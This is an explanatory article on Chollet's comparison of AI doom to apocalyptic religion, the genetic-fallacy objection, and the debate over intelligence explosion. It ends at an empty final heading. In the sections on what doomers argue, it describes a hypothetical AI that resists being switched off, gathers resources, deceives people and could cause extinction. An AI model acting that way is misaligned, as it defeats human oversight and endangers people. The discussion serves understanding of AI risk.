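# François Chollet's comparison of AI doom to apocalyptic religion, and the reply that it is a genetic fallacy

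## What did Chollet say about AI doom and religion?

François Chollet is an AI researcher and software engineer who created Keras, an open-source library that made neural networks much easier to build, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that measure how well a machine handles problems it has never seen. He worked at Google for nine years and left in 2024 to found an AI startup. *Time* put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI that September, according to the introduction to the talk *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. Since 2017 Chollet has argued against the idea that AI will soon destroy or transform the world. Alongside his technical arguments, he has compared the idea to apocalyptic religion or science fiction. A common reply is that this is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin when the origin has no bearing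 on its truth. Whether the reply works depends a good deal on what Chollet claimed, and he has claimed rather different things in different years.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a machine that had memorised the answers to a million tasks would not qualify. The intelligence explosion hypothesis is that an AI able to improve its own design would quickly become far more capable than people. The singularity is the supposed point after which self-improving AI transforms the world in unpredictable ways, good or bad. Singularitarians are the people who expect it, usually with hope.

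AI doom is the view that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. "Doomer" is the usual, often unfriendly, word for someone who holds this view. Doomers don't have to believe in an intelligence explosion, since people could lose control of AI that improved slowly. Eschatology is the part of a religion that deals with the end of history. An apocalyptic or eschatological belief is that history is heading for a final event that destroys the present world and often brings a better one.

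### From "pure fantasy" to "belief system", 2017 to 2019

Chollet's first recorded comment on AI doom is a single sentence in *The future of deep learning*, a May 2017 Keras Blog post that he adapted from his textbook and labelled as speculation. Most of the post is a forecast about research. He thought neural networks would merge with ordinary program code, and that systems would assemble new programs from a growing shared library of reusable parts until they could learn an unfamiliar task from very little data. He wrote that such a system could be called an AGI, but told readers not to expect a "singularitarian robot apocalypse" to follow, because that was "a pure fantasy" that came from misunderstanding both intelligence and technology. He added that the critique did not belong in that post, and he published it in November as an essay against the intelligence explosion.

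This wording is only weak evidence of a religious comparison. People use "apocalypse" for any large disaster, and "robot" and "fantasy" suggest films more than religion. The passage is more useful for showing what Chollet disbelieved. He expected something like AGI to come from a research programme he liked, and he denied that catastrophe would come with it.

The following year, in *What worries me about AI*, Chollet described a danger from organisations that collect personal data. With enough data, they could build psychological profiles that predicted, a few days ahead, when someone would start or end a relationship. *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, a summary from May 2018, likens the essay to an "Oppenheimer moment", in which an insider realises that outsiders need to know about a danger. Chollet therefore thought AI could do serious harm through what companies did with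 it, even though he doubted one particular story about where the technology was going.

Chollet made the comparison at greater length in 2019, in the *François Chollet* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman first asked which of his opinions had drawn the most criticism. Chollet named his essay on the intelligence explosion, and they spent more than twenty minutes on its technical argument, chiefly on whether the slow progress of science is a good guide to self-improving AI. Chollet said it was, but he called the analogy with science an intuition and said that in drawing it he was "not trying to prove anything", only to question a dominant narrative. In the next sentence, he brought up religion to explain why questioning that narrative provokes so much pushback.

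Chollet said that for many people AI is less a branch of computer science than "a belief system", in which the world is heading for the singularity, an event that will transform it and make humans obsolete. He said this belief becomes part of their identity, so questioning it is a personal attack, "almost like saying God doesn't exist". When Fridman suggested that the objections came from imagination and not from science, Chollet agreed.

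Chollet's phrase "for many people" describes some believers and leaves room for others who reached the same view by argument. But he also said that the narrative itself "is not really a scientific argument", which is a judgement on the idea, whoever holds it. That fits poorly with the first part of the conversation, where Fridman had suggested to him that the human brain is unlikely to be the upper limit on intelligence, so a process that built something as good as a brain might keep going. Chollet thought this reasoning was bad, but he answered it as an argument.

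Fridman then asked why people find it so appealing to imagine the destruction of civilisation. "It's a good story," Chollet said, and one that mirrors religious mythology. In the myths of most civilisations, he said, the world moves toward final events that destroy it, and a new and mostly spiritual order arises, "the apocalypse followed by a paradise". He added that everyone needs stories to structure how they see the world, especially on timescales too long for prediction. By his account, sceptics who expect AI to improve gradually, with no great break in history, also rely on a story when they forecast far enough ahead.

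A few minutes later he said he saw no reason why people would not eventually build human-level AI, though he did not think they were close.

### Cults, pensions and the Philosopher's Stone

Chollet used much harsher language in a post on X, available here only as paraphrased in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. The Decoder calls the platform X and describes Chollet as a Google researcher, so he wrote the post between July 2023, when Twitter became X, and November 2024, when he left Google. He said that AI doomers and singularitarians are eschatological cults of a similar form, and that they drive normal people to completely crazy beliefs and behaviour. "Cult" may well be Chollet's own word, but The Decoder does not put that sentence in quotation marks.

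As an example, Chollet said he sometimes heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had given up long-term planning, including saving for retirement. Others had stopped saving because they expected AGI to arrive in the same period and everyone to live in "an Eden of abundance and bliss". The pairing is shrewd because two groups with opposite expectations make the same decision about saving, which is what one would predict if believing in a coming final event mattered more than what the event was supposed to be. In 2019 Chollet had described destruction and paradise as successive parts of one story, whereas here he attributed the two expectations to different people.

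He also argued that both groups were wrong because the AI of the day still lacked intelligence and generality. He said that a takeover by Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was not worth worrying about, and that people would still need a pension even if AI became more general in the coming years. This is an object-level argument, one about AI itself and not the people who fear it, so it has to be judged separately from the word "cult".

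In the post, Chollet was responding to messages that an X user called Angantýr had collected and shared from the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. One person wrote of "months of grief", and another of six months of panic while trying to save their family. Someone had trouble sleeping, eating and focusing, and someone else felt very anxious and close to depressed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, reacted to the same messages in terms similar to Chollet's. Angantýr considered the people who wrote them victims of a "malicious ideology", said the aim was not to mock them, and acknowledged that the group's members were not all affected alike. One person, though, reminded the others that all they had was expert opinion, and that experts are often wrong.

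The messages are real but weak evidence. They show that some people in one chat group were suffering, but a critic of the group chose them, so they don't show how common such distress is among people who worry about AI, or whether those people were anxious before they heard of it. They also don't point to a cult in particular, because anyone who sincerely believed that their family was going to die would probably lose sleep and grieve, whatever had persuaded them.

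The retirement example has better support, at least in that such people exist. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, drawing on reporting by *The Atlantic*, gives the example of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. But Soares doesn't fit Chollet's description well, because he works on the subject professionally, and Chollet had in mind ordinary members of the public whom the doomers had misled.

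Whether it is crazy to stop saving for retirement depends on how likely doom is. Someone with good reason to be nearly certain that the world will end in fifteen years has little use for a pension. But someone who puts the chance at 20%, a figure that would alarm most people, should keep paying into one, because they still have an 80% chance of needing it. Chollet's complaint therefore applies most strongly to people who are certain of doom. Someone can think AI doom is quite likely, and campaign against it, without doing anything Chollet would have to call crazy.

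In a thread on X in January 2024, Chollet made a different comparison, likening popular ideas of AGI to the Philosopher's Stone, the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold and prolong life. Alchemy has no judgement day, so he presumably meant that both are imagined as a single discovery that would give its finder almost unlimited power. He was criticizing what people imagine AGI to be, and the criticism applies as much to investors who hope for boundless wealth as to people who fear extinction.

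### Chollet's later view of AGI

Since then, Chollet's statements about AGI have mostly been about how to reach it and how soon. In the August 2024 talk, he argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could not become AGI just by getting bigger, and that their apparent progress in weak areas came from superficial fixes. In August 2025, he shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five.

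AI models have since improved on his own tests faster than most people expected. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts an AI into small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal, and the leading models at first scored under 1%. On September 3, Greg Kamradt reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model had scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. It used the organisers' standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it carry notes forward. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, which led Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, to credit the software around the model for the higher figure. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the older ARC-AGI-2 in the results of December 4, and that the best of them reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03%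 for the previous year's winner.

These scores undercut one part of what Chollet told people about their pensions, but they do much less to undercut the rest. "Today's AI lacks generality" was a claim about the AI of 2023 or 2024, and it needs to be checked again before anyone applies it to late 2026. But Chollet had accepted since 2017 that AGI was possible, and he used the word fantasy for the apocalypse that other people expected to follow it. He can move his AGI forecast five years closer without conceding anything about extinction. A doomer will answer that the date matters a great deal, because it determines how long people have to make such a system safe. The comparison to religion does not help either side with that disagreement, which is about AI and the time available.

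### Three claims to keep apart

Chollet's remarks about religion contain a claim about resemblance, a claim about psychology and a claim about harm, and each needs its own evidence.

Chollet claims that belief in the singularity or in AI doom is similar in structure to religious belief about the end of the world. Anyone can check this by comparing the two, without interviewing believers.

Chollet thinks people find the AI doom story appealing because of its shape, and get angry with critics because the story is part of their identity. This psychological explanation could be false even if the story perfectly resembled apocalyptic religion, because people might have come to the view through arguments and never noticed the likeness. The evidence he offered Fridman, the pushback he had received, is weak. Believers get angry when someone attacks their faith, but people also get angry when someone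 dismisses a danger they think they have good reason to fear, and both kinds of anger look much the same to the critic.

The harm is the grief in the Discord messages and the abandoned pensions, and it would be just as real if AI doom resembled no religion. But calling that harm needless assumes the danger is small, and Chollet has to rely on his technical arguments to show that.

Of the three claims, only the psychological one depends on the resemblance. If belief in AI doom does not resemble belief in a religious apocalypse, or resembles it no more than any gloomy forecast does, then the resemblance cannot be what attracts people to it.

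## How closely does belief in AI doom resemble apocalyptic religion?

The best-known academic version of the comparison, Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), appeared nine years before Chollet's first remark on the subject. Geraci identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Believers felt alienated in the world as it was, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live there. Geraci found the same elements in popular science books about robotics and AI. The enthusiasts he described were frustrated with bodily life and looked forward to copying their minds into computers and sharing a virtual world with intelligent machines. They would also be immortal, since a computer can copy a file any number of times.

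The likeness is close, but none of the three elements is a catastrophe. The books were by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others who imagined AI bringing about a paradise, and researchers feel freest to speculate in popular books. Geraci therefore gives good reason to think that some prominent enthusiasts hoped for something very like a Christian heaven, but his evidence shows much less about people who fear AI.

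Such hopes can also be called apocalyptic, since the Greek word means "revelation". In the Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025), Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature, says that people in the ancient world did not think of the apocalyptic as negative. Jews and Christians drew encouragement from it in times of persecution. By that standard, Kurzweil is a better example of apocalyptic belief than any doomer. He expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, and when the reporter asked whether he considered AI his religion, he eventually said "Yes".

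A doomer can accept Kurzweil's answer without applying it to their own beliefs. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped lead a 2023 call to pause the training of powerful AI, told the same reporter that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. He called the race to build a machine god "pseudoreligious". So at least one prominent person who worries about AI makes Chollet's comparison himself, but applies it to the people building AI.

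### Thelot's six stages

Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), offers a template for testing the comparison. It divides most apocalyptic stories into six stages: the world is soiled, someone prophesies a cataclysm, a period of tribulation begins, humanity comes to the edge of destruction, a divine or other higher power intervenes, and a utopia follows. Thelot finds an AI counterpart for each stage.

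Thelot cites discontent with imperfect human bodies and minds as the soiled state. That is the complaint of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the body, mind and lifespan. But people who fear extinction usually think the present world is worth keeping.

The prophecy in Thelot's AI version is also an optimistic one, since it promises that AI will free people from their mortal bodies. Doomers fit his general description of this stage better than his own example does, because they warn of a cataclysm and urge people to act. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who began speaking about the dangers of AI after leaving Google in 2023, told the Associated Press, "We're trying to wake people up." But Hinton doesn't claim to have been sent by God, and anyone who campaigns about a danger is trying to wake people up.

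In the comparison, tribulation corresponds to mass unemployment and social upheaval. Many doomers do expect these, but their argument doesn't depend on them, and a sudden takeover would leave no time for them. The tribulation in religious stories also sorts people, usually leaving only the worthy, whereas an AI that wiped out humanity would kill everyone. The closest parallel to divine judgement in discussions of AI is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future AI torments people who knew it was possible and did nothing to help create it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines its debt to older religious arguments, and here the likeness is hard to deny. The idea caused uproar and anxiety on the forum where it first appeared, but the usual case for AI doom does not depend on it.

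AI doom fits the fourth stage best, in which humanity's survival is at stake, though that is almost true by definition. Thelot adds that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, resembles the Antichrist because it might deceive people into trusting it while pursuing its own ends. However, the Antichrist loses in the Book of Revelation.

Thelot casts the researcher who solves the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people want) as the saviour who intervenes. Thelot also allows a secular version of this stage, in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. This makes the template very loose, because it would then fit any disaster that people might prevent, including ones that nobody would call religious.

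The template fails at the last stage. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive, and Chollet told Fridman much the same. A Christian who takes Revelation literally does expect the cataclysm and then paradise, but a doomer sees them as alternatives, because if the AI kills everyone, no one is left to enjoy the utopia. Thelot gets a complete story only by combining the optimists' hopes with the doomers' fears, and there may be few people who believe all of it.

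Some doomers do still hope for the paradise, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them, and Nate Soares argue for an immediate halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but a review in Arc points out that they think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable. They see extinction as the obstacle between humanity and something wonderful. That view is closer to Thelot's story than a plain fear of dying is, though the order of events differs.

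### Gods, cargo cults and rival sects

Chollet was one of several critics of the technology industry who made comparisons with religion at about the same time. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk from October 2016, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski compared the imagined machine with God. He said it is omnipotent and omniscient, and either benevolent or "the Devil and you are at its mercy". He argued that atheists can have the comforts of faith this way because they imagine building their god instead of believing in one from the start. He also counted four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal, including by persuading whoever runs our simulated universe to restore a backup.

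The second half of his remark about God and the Devil covers doom, which Geraci's three elements don't. But belief in doom only requires an AI that can outwit and overpower people, not an omnipotent one. Cegłowski's other signs of religion, that believers feel a sense of urgency and ask for money, also apply to most charities.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium in 2017, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, listed five assumptions behind the idea of an AI takeover, among them that intelligence can grow without limit, and argued that there was no evidence for any of them. He concluded that the idea was "more akin to a religious belief", and compared it to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose followers waited for aircraft to come back with more goods. By "religious" he mostly meant that the idea lacked evidence, and his argument depends little on its likeness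 to any actual religion. Kelly allowed that the chance of an AI singularity was above zero, and he called it a religious idea "at this moment", so anyone who repeats his description now has to check the five assumptions against the AI of 2026.

In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, which The Economist first published in 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell traced both the hopes and the fears about AI to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought the result might be delightful or awful. Kurzweil developed the first possibility and Yudkowsky the second, and Farrell treats their followers as two sides of a religious schism. This would explain why Chollet found people on both sides giving up their pensions. However, Farrell's best evidence of actual religiosity comes from the optimists. The venture capitalist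 Marc Andreessen used "we believe" 113 times in his manifesto for technological progress, and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, describes itself as a "meta-religion".

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, says that technology billionaires have found "almost a religious faith" that gives them moral absolution, a sense of meaning and the promise of escaping every limit, including death. He made the comparison in an interview that Hendrix (2025) published as *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*. He also says there that some of their ideas come from Christian millenarian thought of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. This is a stronger claim than resemblance, but he does not show in the interview how the ideas were passed down.

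Becker's main targets are again the optimists, but he includes the doomers in what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation". *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes his summary of it: align the AI, avert the apocalypse and let technology handle the rest. This describes Yudkowsky better than Thelot's stages do, since the apocalypse is something to avert on the way to paradise, but it poorly describes a doomer who has no interest in paradise.

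### The TESCREAL label

The broadest version of the charge comes from the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They regard these as an overlapping bundle of beliefs behind the race to build AGI. Extropians and cosmists hope for posthuman minds that spread through space. Rationalists try to improve human reasoning, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" and the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists a "clash of eschatologies".

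Torres has some personal evidence for this. They took up transhumanism after leaving evangelical Christianity, and they say it filled "a religion-shaped hole". Like Kurzweil's answer, this is good evidence about one person, and it concerns transhumanism rather than fear of AI.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres writes as if everyone who held one of these beliefs held all of them. Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, says it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without accepting transhumanism. The TESCREAL label also groups Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, with Andreessen, who thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan told Religion News Service that the two sides also expect different things from AI. Andreessen thinks it will transform the world as the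 internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal.

Brennan concedes that the label has a use. A medieval peasant who met a Democrat and a Republican would mostly notice what they had in common, such as the belief that citizens should elect their leaders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon get very odd. This is a reason to treat them as members of one school of thought, but not much of a reason to call the school a religion, since liberal democracy doesn't become a religion when rival parties take it for granted.

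Torres's own expectations are another problem for the label. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", and Brennan notes that they support a moratorium on AI research. Torres is a doomer in the ordinary sense of the word but also a self-described apostate from the bundle, so expecting AI to cause human extinction cannot be what makes someone a member of its religion.

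### What doomers add and leave out

Doomers describe a physical mechanism by which AI could cause human extinction. Brennan explains that companies may build extraordinarily powerful AI without knowing how to make it do what they want. Programmers can switch off and repair an ordinary program that malfunctions, but an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and might drive them extinct to do so. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

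People can dispute every step of this argument, and the critics who call belief in AI doom a religion do. Cegłowski argues that a complex mind would probably have complex motives, so it would not single-mindedly turn the world into paper clips. Kelly argues that thinking alone cannot speed up experiments that take months or years. They could hardly argue this way with someone who reported only a vision.

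The mechanism of AI doom involves no supernatural agent. Geraci told the Associated Press that AI enthusiasts "slide out God" and put some cosmic law of science in his place. That substitution may not matter much if we only compare the plots of the two stories. It matters more for doom, because the God of Revelation has a purpose for history and cares who deserves to be saved, while a machine seeking resources has no such purpose or concern.

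Doomers also tend to state probabilities. Researchers who study threats to human survival estimate the chances of different disasters and compare them. Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, and many people who worry about AI estimate the chance that it will do so. Preachers rarely compare the likelihood of their own apocalypse with that of others. This difference doesn't always hold, since the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents extinction as certain once the AI is built, and a stated probability may reflect only a feeling.

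Most believers in a religious apocalypse look forward to at least its outcome, while doomers campaign to prevent theirs. Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, makes this contrast less sharp in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. He says both kinds of warning tend to be conditional: some people will be spared if they are faithful, or if developers align AI with human values. Prophecy can indeed be conditional. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall, but God spares it when they repent. The remedies still differ in kind, because the religious one requires sincere faith or repentance, while a ban on training the largest models would work just as well if everyone obeyed it grudgingly.

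### Religion, or something like it

Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, studied posts, books and interviews by prominent people in AI. They argue that these people unknowingly re-enact patterns of speech from the Hebrew prophets, offering doom and salvation together in a time of crisis. The parallels in rhetoric are real, but the claim that speakers follow a template unknowingly is hard to test, because their denials wouldn't count as evidence against it.

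Lagerkvist and colleagues apply the idea of apocalypse more loosely than the definitions they quote. One defines an apocalypse as a text in which a person receives a divine or transcendent revelation. Another says the apocalyptic worldview assumes a hidden transcendent reality and two irreducible forces at war, usually good and evil. Doomers claim no revelation, and the AI they fear need not be evil. They find "a sense of two camps" in talk about AI, but the same could be found in most political arguments.

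Boris Rähme and Inken Prohl suggest an in-between category, "formations analogous to religion", for hybrids that combine religious and secular elements into something new, according to Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes* (2025). Kurzweil's singularity fits this description very well. It includes discontent with the body, a new world and eternal life, and Kurzweil himself accepts the word "religion".

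Belief in AI doom only partly resembles apocalyptic religion. Like apocalyptic believers, all doomers expect an enormous and perhaps final disaster and want to warn people about it, as would anyone who thought an asteroid was on its way. The resemblance is much closer for those who, like Yudkowsky, also believe that a paradise awaits humanity if it gets AI right. None of these writers has counted how many doomers believe that, so Chollet's comparison is poorly supported for the group as a whole, though it is well supported for some of the people he had in mind.

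## Is the comparison a genetic fallacy?

The reply that Chollet's comparison is a genetic fallacy is based on the idea that AI could turn out to be dangerous even if the resemblance were perfect and every doomer had taken their expectations from the Book of Revelation.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term "genetic fallacy" to about the 1920s or 1930s, when it meant confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. Logicians now apply it to beliefs of any kind. Klement gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive is unattractive, but it isn't evidence for or against her position.

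Origins do matter in some cases. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat because they saw it there in good light, that origin is an excellent reason to think the belief true. Klement points out that it is much harder to show that a belief is false by pointing to a bad origin. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic would need to trace it to a source that produces false beliefs far more often than true ones. Klement thinks such cases are rare, though trusting an astrologer's very detailed prediction about someone's life may be one.

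In a debunking argument, the debunker shows that a belief came from a process that doesn't track the truth, and concludes that the believer has no good reason to hold it. This is a more modest conclusion than that the belief is false. For example, showing that a forecast of rain came from a Magic 8 Ball removes the reason to trust the forecast, but doesn't show that it will stay dry.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, distinguishes what first caused a belief from all the support it has now. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but so many experiments have since confirmed it that the dream no longer matters. Where the evidence is less clear-cut, Yudkowsky thinks people should pay attention to where their ideas came from. Nobody has comparably strong evidence about what a superintelligence would do, so the origin of belief in AI doom is at least relevant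 by the standard of Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer. He adds, however, that technical arguments take priority over psychoanalysing the people who make them.

### Three arguments from the same comparison

Critics can use the resemblance to argue that AI doom is false:

- AI doom resembles apocalyptic myth.
- Apocalyptic myths are false.
- Therefore, AI doom is false.

The resemblance between AI doom and apocalyptic religion doesn't show that AI doom is false, because two stories can resemble each other when only one is true. Yudkowsky quotes a standard example: "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars". Strictly speaking, the argument is about resemblance rather than origins, since a resemblance can be a coincidence. It would need the further premise that beliefs resembling apocalyptic religion are nearly always false, and the record of failed prophecies could at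 most make that premise probable.

A different argument starts from what people want:

- People believe in AI doom because they need stories in which history has a dramatic end.
- That need would lead them to believe it whether or not AI was dangerous.
- They have no other good reason to believe it.
- Therefore, their belief is unjustified.

This is a debunking argument, and it works if its premises are true. It depends most on the third premise. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* uses a made-up case about Sigmund Freud to show what goes wrong without it. If Freud had said that a patient's reasons for believing in God must be faulty because she needed a strong father figure, he would have committed the fallacy, since she might also have had good reasons.

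The argument therefore has to be made person by person. It may succeed against someone who is frightened of AI but can't say why a machine would resist being switched off, but it fails against someone who can defend each step of that reasoning, until a critic finds a bad step. Even if it succeeded against every doomer, AI might still be dangerous.

In his post, Yudkowsky warns that people tend to find support everywhere for an idea they already have, so they should be extremely suspicious if they still believe the early suggestions of a source they later rejected. This helps Chollet, since it could apply to someone who learned about AI from Kurzweil and stopped believing in the paradise but still believes in the intelligence explosion. Such a person has reason to re-examine the arguments and be ready to change their mind.

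Finally, there is the argument about identity:

- Belief in the singularity is part of many people's identity.
- People resist attacks on their identity.
- Therefore, they resist criticism of the singularity.

This is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether the singularity will happen, since people build identities around true beliefs too. It would become a fallacy if Chollet treated the hostility as a sign that he was right. He raised that possibility himself in a tweet, asking whether getting nothing but insults and stupid arguments confirmed his view or only reflected the kind of people who argue online. Yudkowsky quotes the tweet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

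Chollet's words fit the identity argument best, because he brought up religion to explain the pushback he had received. His remarks about appealing stories also supply the first premise of the debunking argument, and his comment that the narrative isn't really scientific comes close to supplying the third. But he never quite drew that argument's conclusion, and he didn't argue that AI doom is false because it resembles a myth. The reasons he gave Fridman for disbelieving in an intelligence explosion were about science and the nature of intelligence. The accusation of a genetic fallacy is fair only if he meant the comparison to dismiss the arguments that some doomers do give.

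Chollet had come closer to open debunking in *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet 2012). He remarked that the predicted date, often 2040, would arrive just in time to save the singularity's proponents from old age, and sarcastically called this "a weird coincidence that ought to be ignored". The suspicion of wishful thinking is a decent reason to distrust a date that has little other support. But it applies only to people who want the singularity to come, and few doomers want the catastrophe they predict.

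Some doomers rely on genetic reasoning themselves. Someone who says that so many brilliant people fear AI that the fear must have some basis is inferring that a belief is true because people hold it. Klement accepts that this inference can be sound, provided the belief's truth best explains why people hold it. But a critic may then offer a better explanation, and Chollet's is that the story is appealing. That would be a legitimate answer to the person in the PauseAI chat who said that all they had was expert opinion. But Chollet would also need evidence that the story's appeal had influenced the experts, and he hasn't given any.

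### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

Chollet had set out his technical case in a November 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The comparison would look more like an evasion if he had offered nothing else.

He argued there that intelligence depends on its environment. He wrote that a mind develops together with a body, a culture and problems to solve, so engineers couldn't just keep making a brain in a jar more intelligent on its own. He also wrote that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if his genius hadn't met a big problem at the right time.

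He also argued that bottlenecks prevent runaway self-improvement. When one part of a system gets better, another part starts to limit the whole system. He asked Fridman to imagine a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. Air resistance would still limit its speed, and without air something else would, perhaps the speed of light.

His main example was science, which already improves itself by producing better computers and instruments. But Chollet said it consumes exponentially more resources while its output grows only linearly. Researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, they spend more time coordinating, and the easy experiments are already done. As evidence, he cited Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the significance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years and found no explosive growth in the ratings.

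In a mathematical version of the argument in the 2012 essay, Chollet assumed that each discovery an AI makes about AI is worth less than the one before by a constant factor f, so the Nth is worth K/f^N, where K is constant. The AI works faster as it learns more. But the values of its discoveries add up to a finite total, so its speed levels off while its discoveries keep losing value, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. It could sustain linear progress only if someone gave it exponentially more computing power.

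He based the shrinking on a simulation in which researchers took turns choosing the most valuable discoveries they could make with the effort they had. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points for impact, the second 310 and the third 246. The scores did not fall by a constant factor, since the second was 39% of the first and the third was 79% of the second.

The model also assumes much of its conclusion, since a finite total value of discoveries rules out endless growth. That total could still be large. If each discovery is worth about 1% less than the last, together they are worth about a hundred times the first. Chollet allowed that progress could be exponential for a while if there were enough big discoveries to make. That would be enough for a doomer's argument, because an AI doesn't have to improve forever to escape human control.

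### What the critics answered

Some readers were convinced. Lemire (2017), in *Science and Technology links (December 1st, 2017)*, said that Chollet "convincingly tears apart" the theory, and agreed that becoming more intelligent means building more tools, which takes time. But Lemire, a computer scientist, already held much the same view, having published a similar argument a week earlier.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded, but he said the essay had mostly "kept to the object-level arguments". He usually responded to an argument by asking why it didn't also rule out human beings. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and even the cleverest don't build rockets, but people have walked on the Moon. He thought the small differences between human brains were a poor guide to what a very different kind of mind could do.

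He accepted that any mind needs some experience, but not that it must need a lot. In three days, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had taught itself to play Go far better than any person, without studying human games. Go is a convenient example, though, because a program can play against itself as fast as its computers allow. An AI learning biology might have to wait for cells to grow.

Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. He took it to mean that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answered that the real world isn't a random sample of possible problems. If a coin has come up heads a thousand times in a row, it makes sense to expect heads again, and that would be no better than guessing only in a world without patterns. This seems right, and it rebuts the essay's most sweeping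 claim but not its argument about bottlenecks.

Another critic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, called the theorem trivial in *Quickies* and said that citing it was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in the essay, but nothing that came close to proving an intelligence explosion impossible. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side. Chollet did promise a proof of impossibility in his title. When he later spoke to Fridman, he offered the comparison with science only as an intuition, which is much easier to defend.

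His critics disagreed with each other about that comparison. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky broadly accepted that science had recently progressed linearly, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble. Boaz Barak, also a computer scientist, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely makes a person influential. But he thought science was speeding up, because each advance provides tools for the next. He also thought that simulating even average people in greater numbers and at higher speed would accelerate it further.

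Barak also made a religious comparison: he saw no more use in treating algorithms as if they were people than in treating the weather as a god. That opinion is compatible with his agreement with "the alarmists" that people should worry about technology that could do great harm and whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

None of these three critics accused Chollet of a genetic fallacy. They were answering his technical essay. People who do make that accusation generally direct it at the idea that AI doom is a religion, whoever puts it forward.

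Chollet has continued to make technical arguments. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a later post saying that intelligence has an upper bound, and that increasing it is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, which at some point is round enough. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but thinks the post is mostly wrong. A bound is reassuring only if people are already close to it. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 2017, observing that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either. Barak's point about numbers and speed also applies, since a million fast copies of a mind no better than ours could accomplish a great deal.

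### Bottlenecks in 2026

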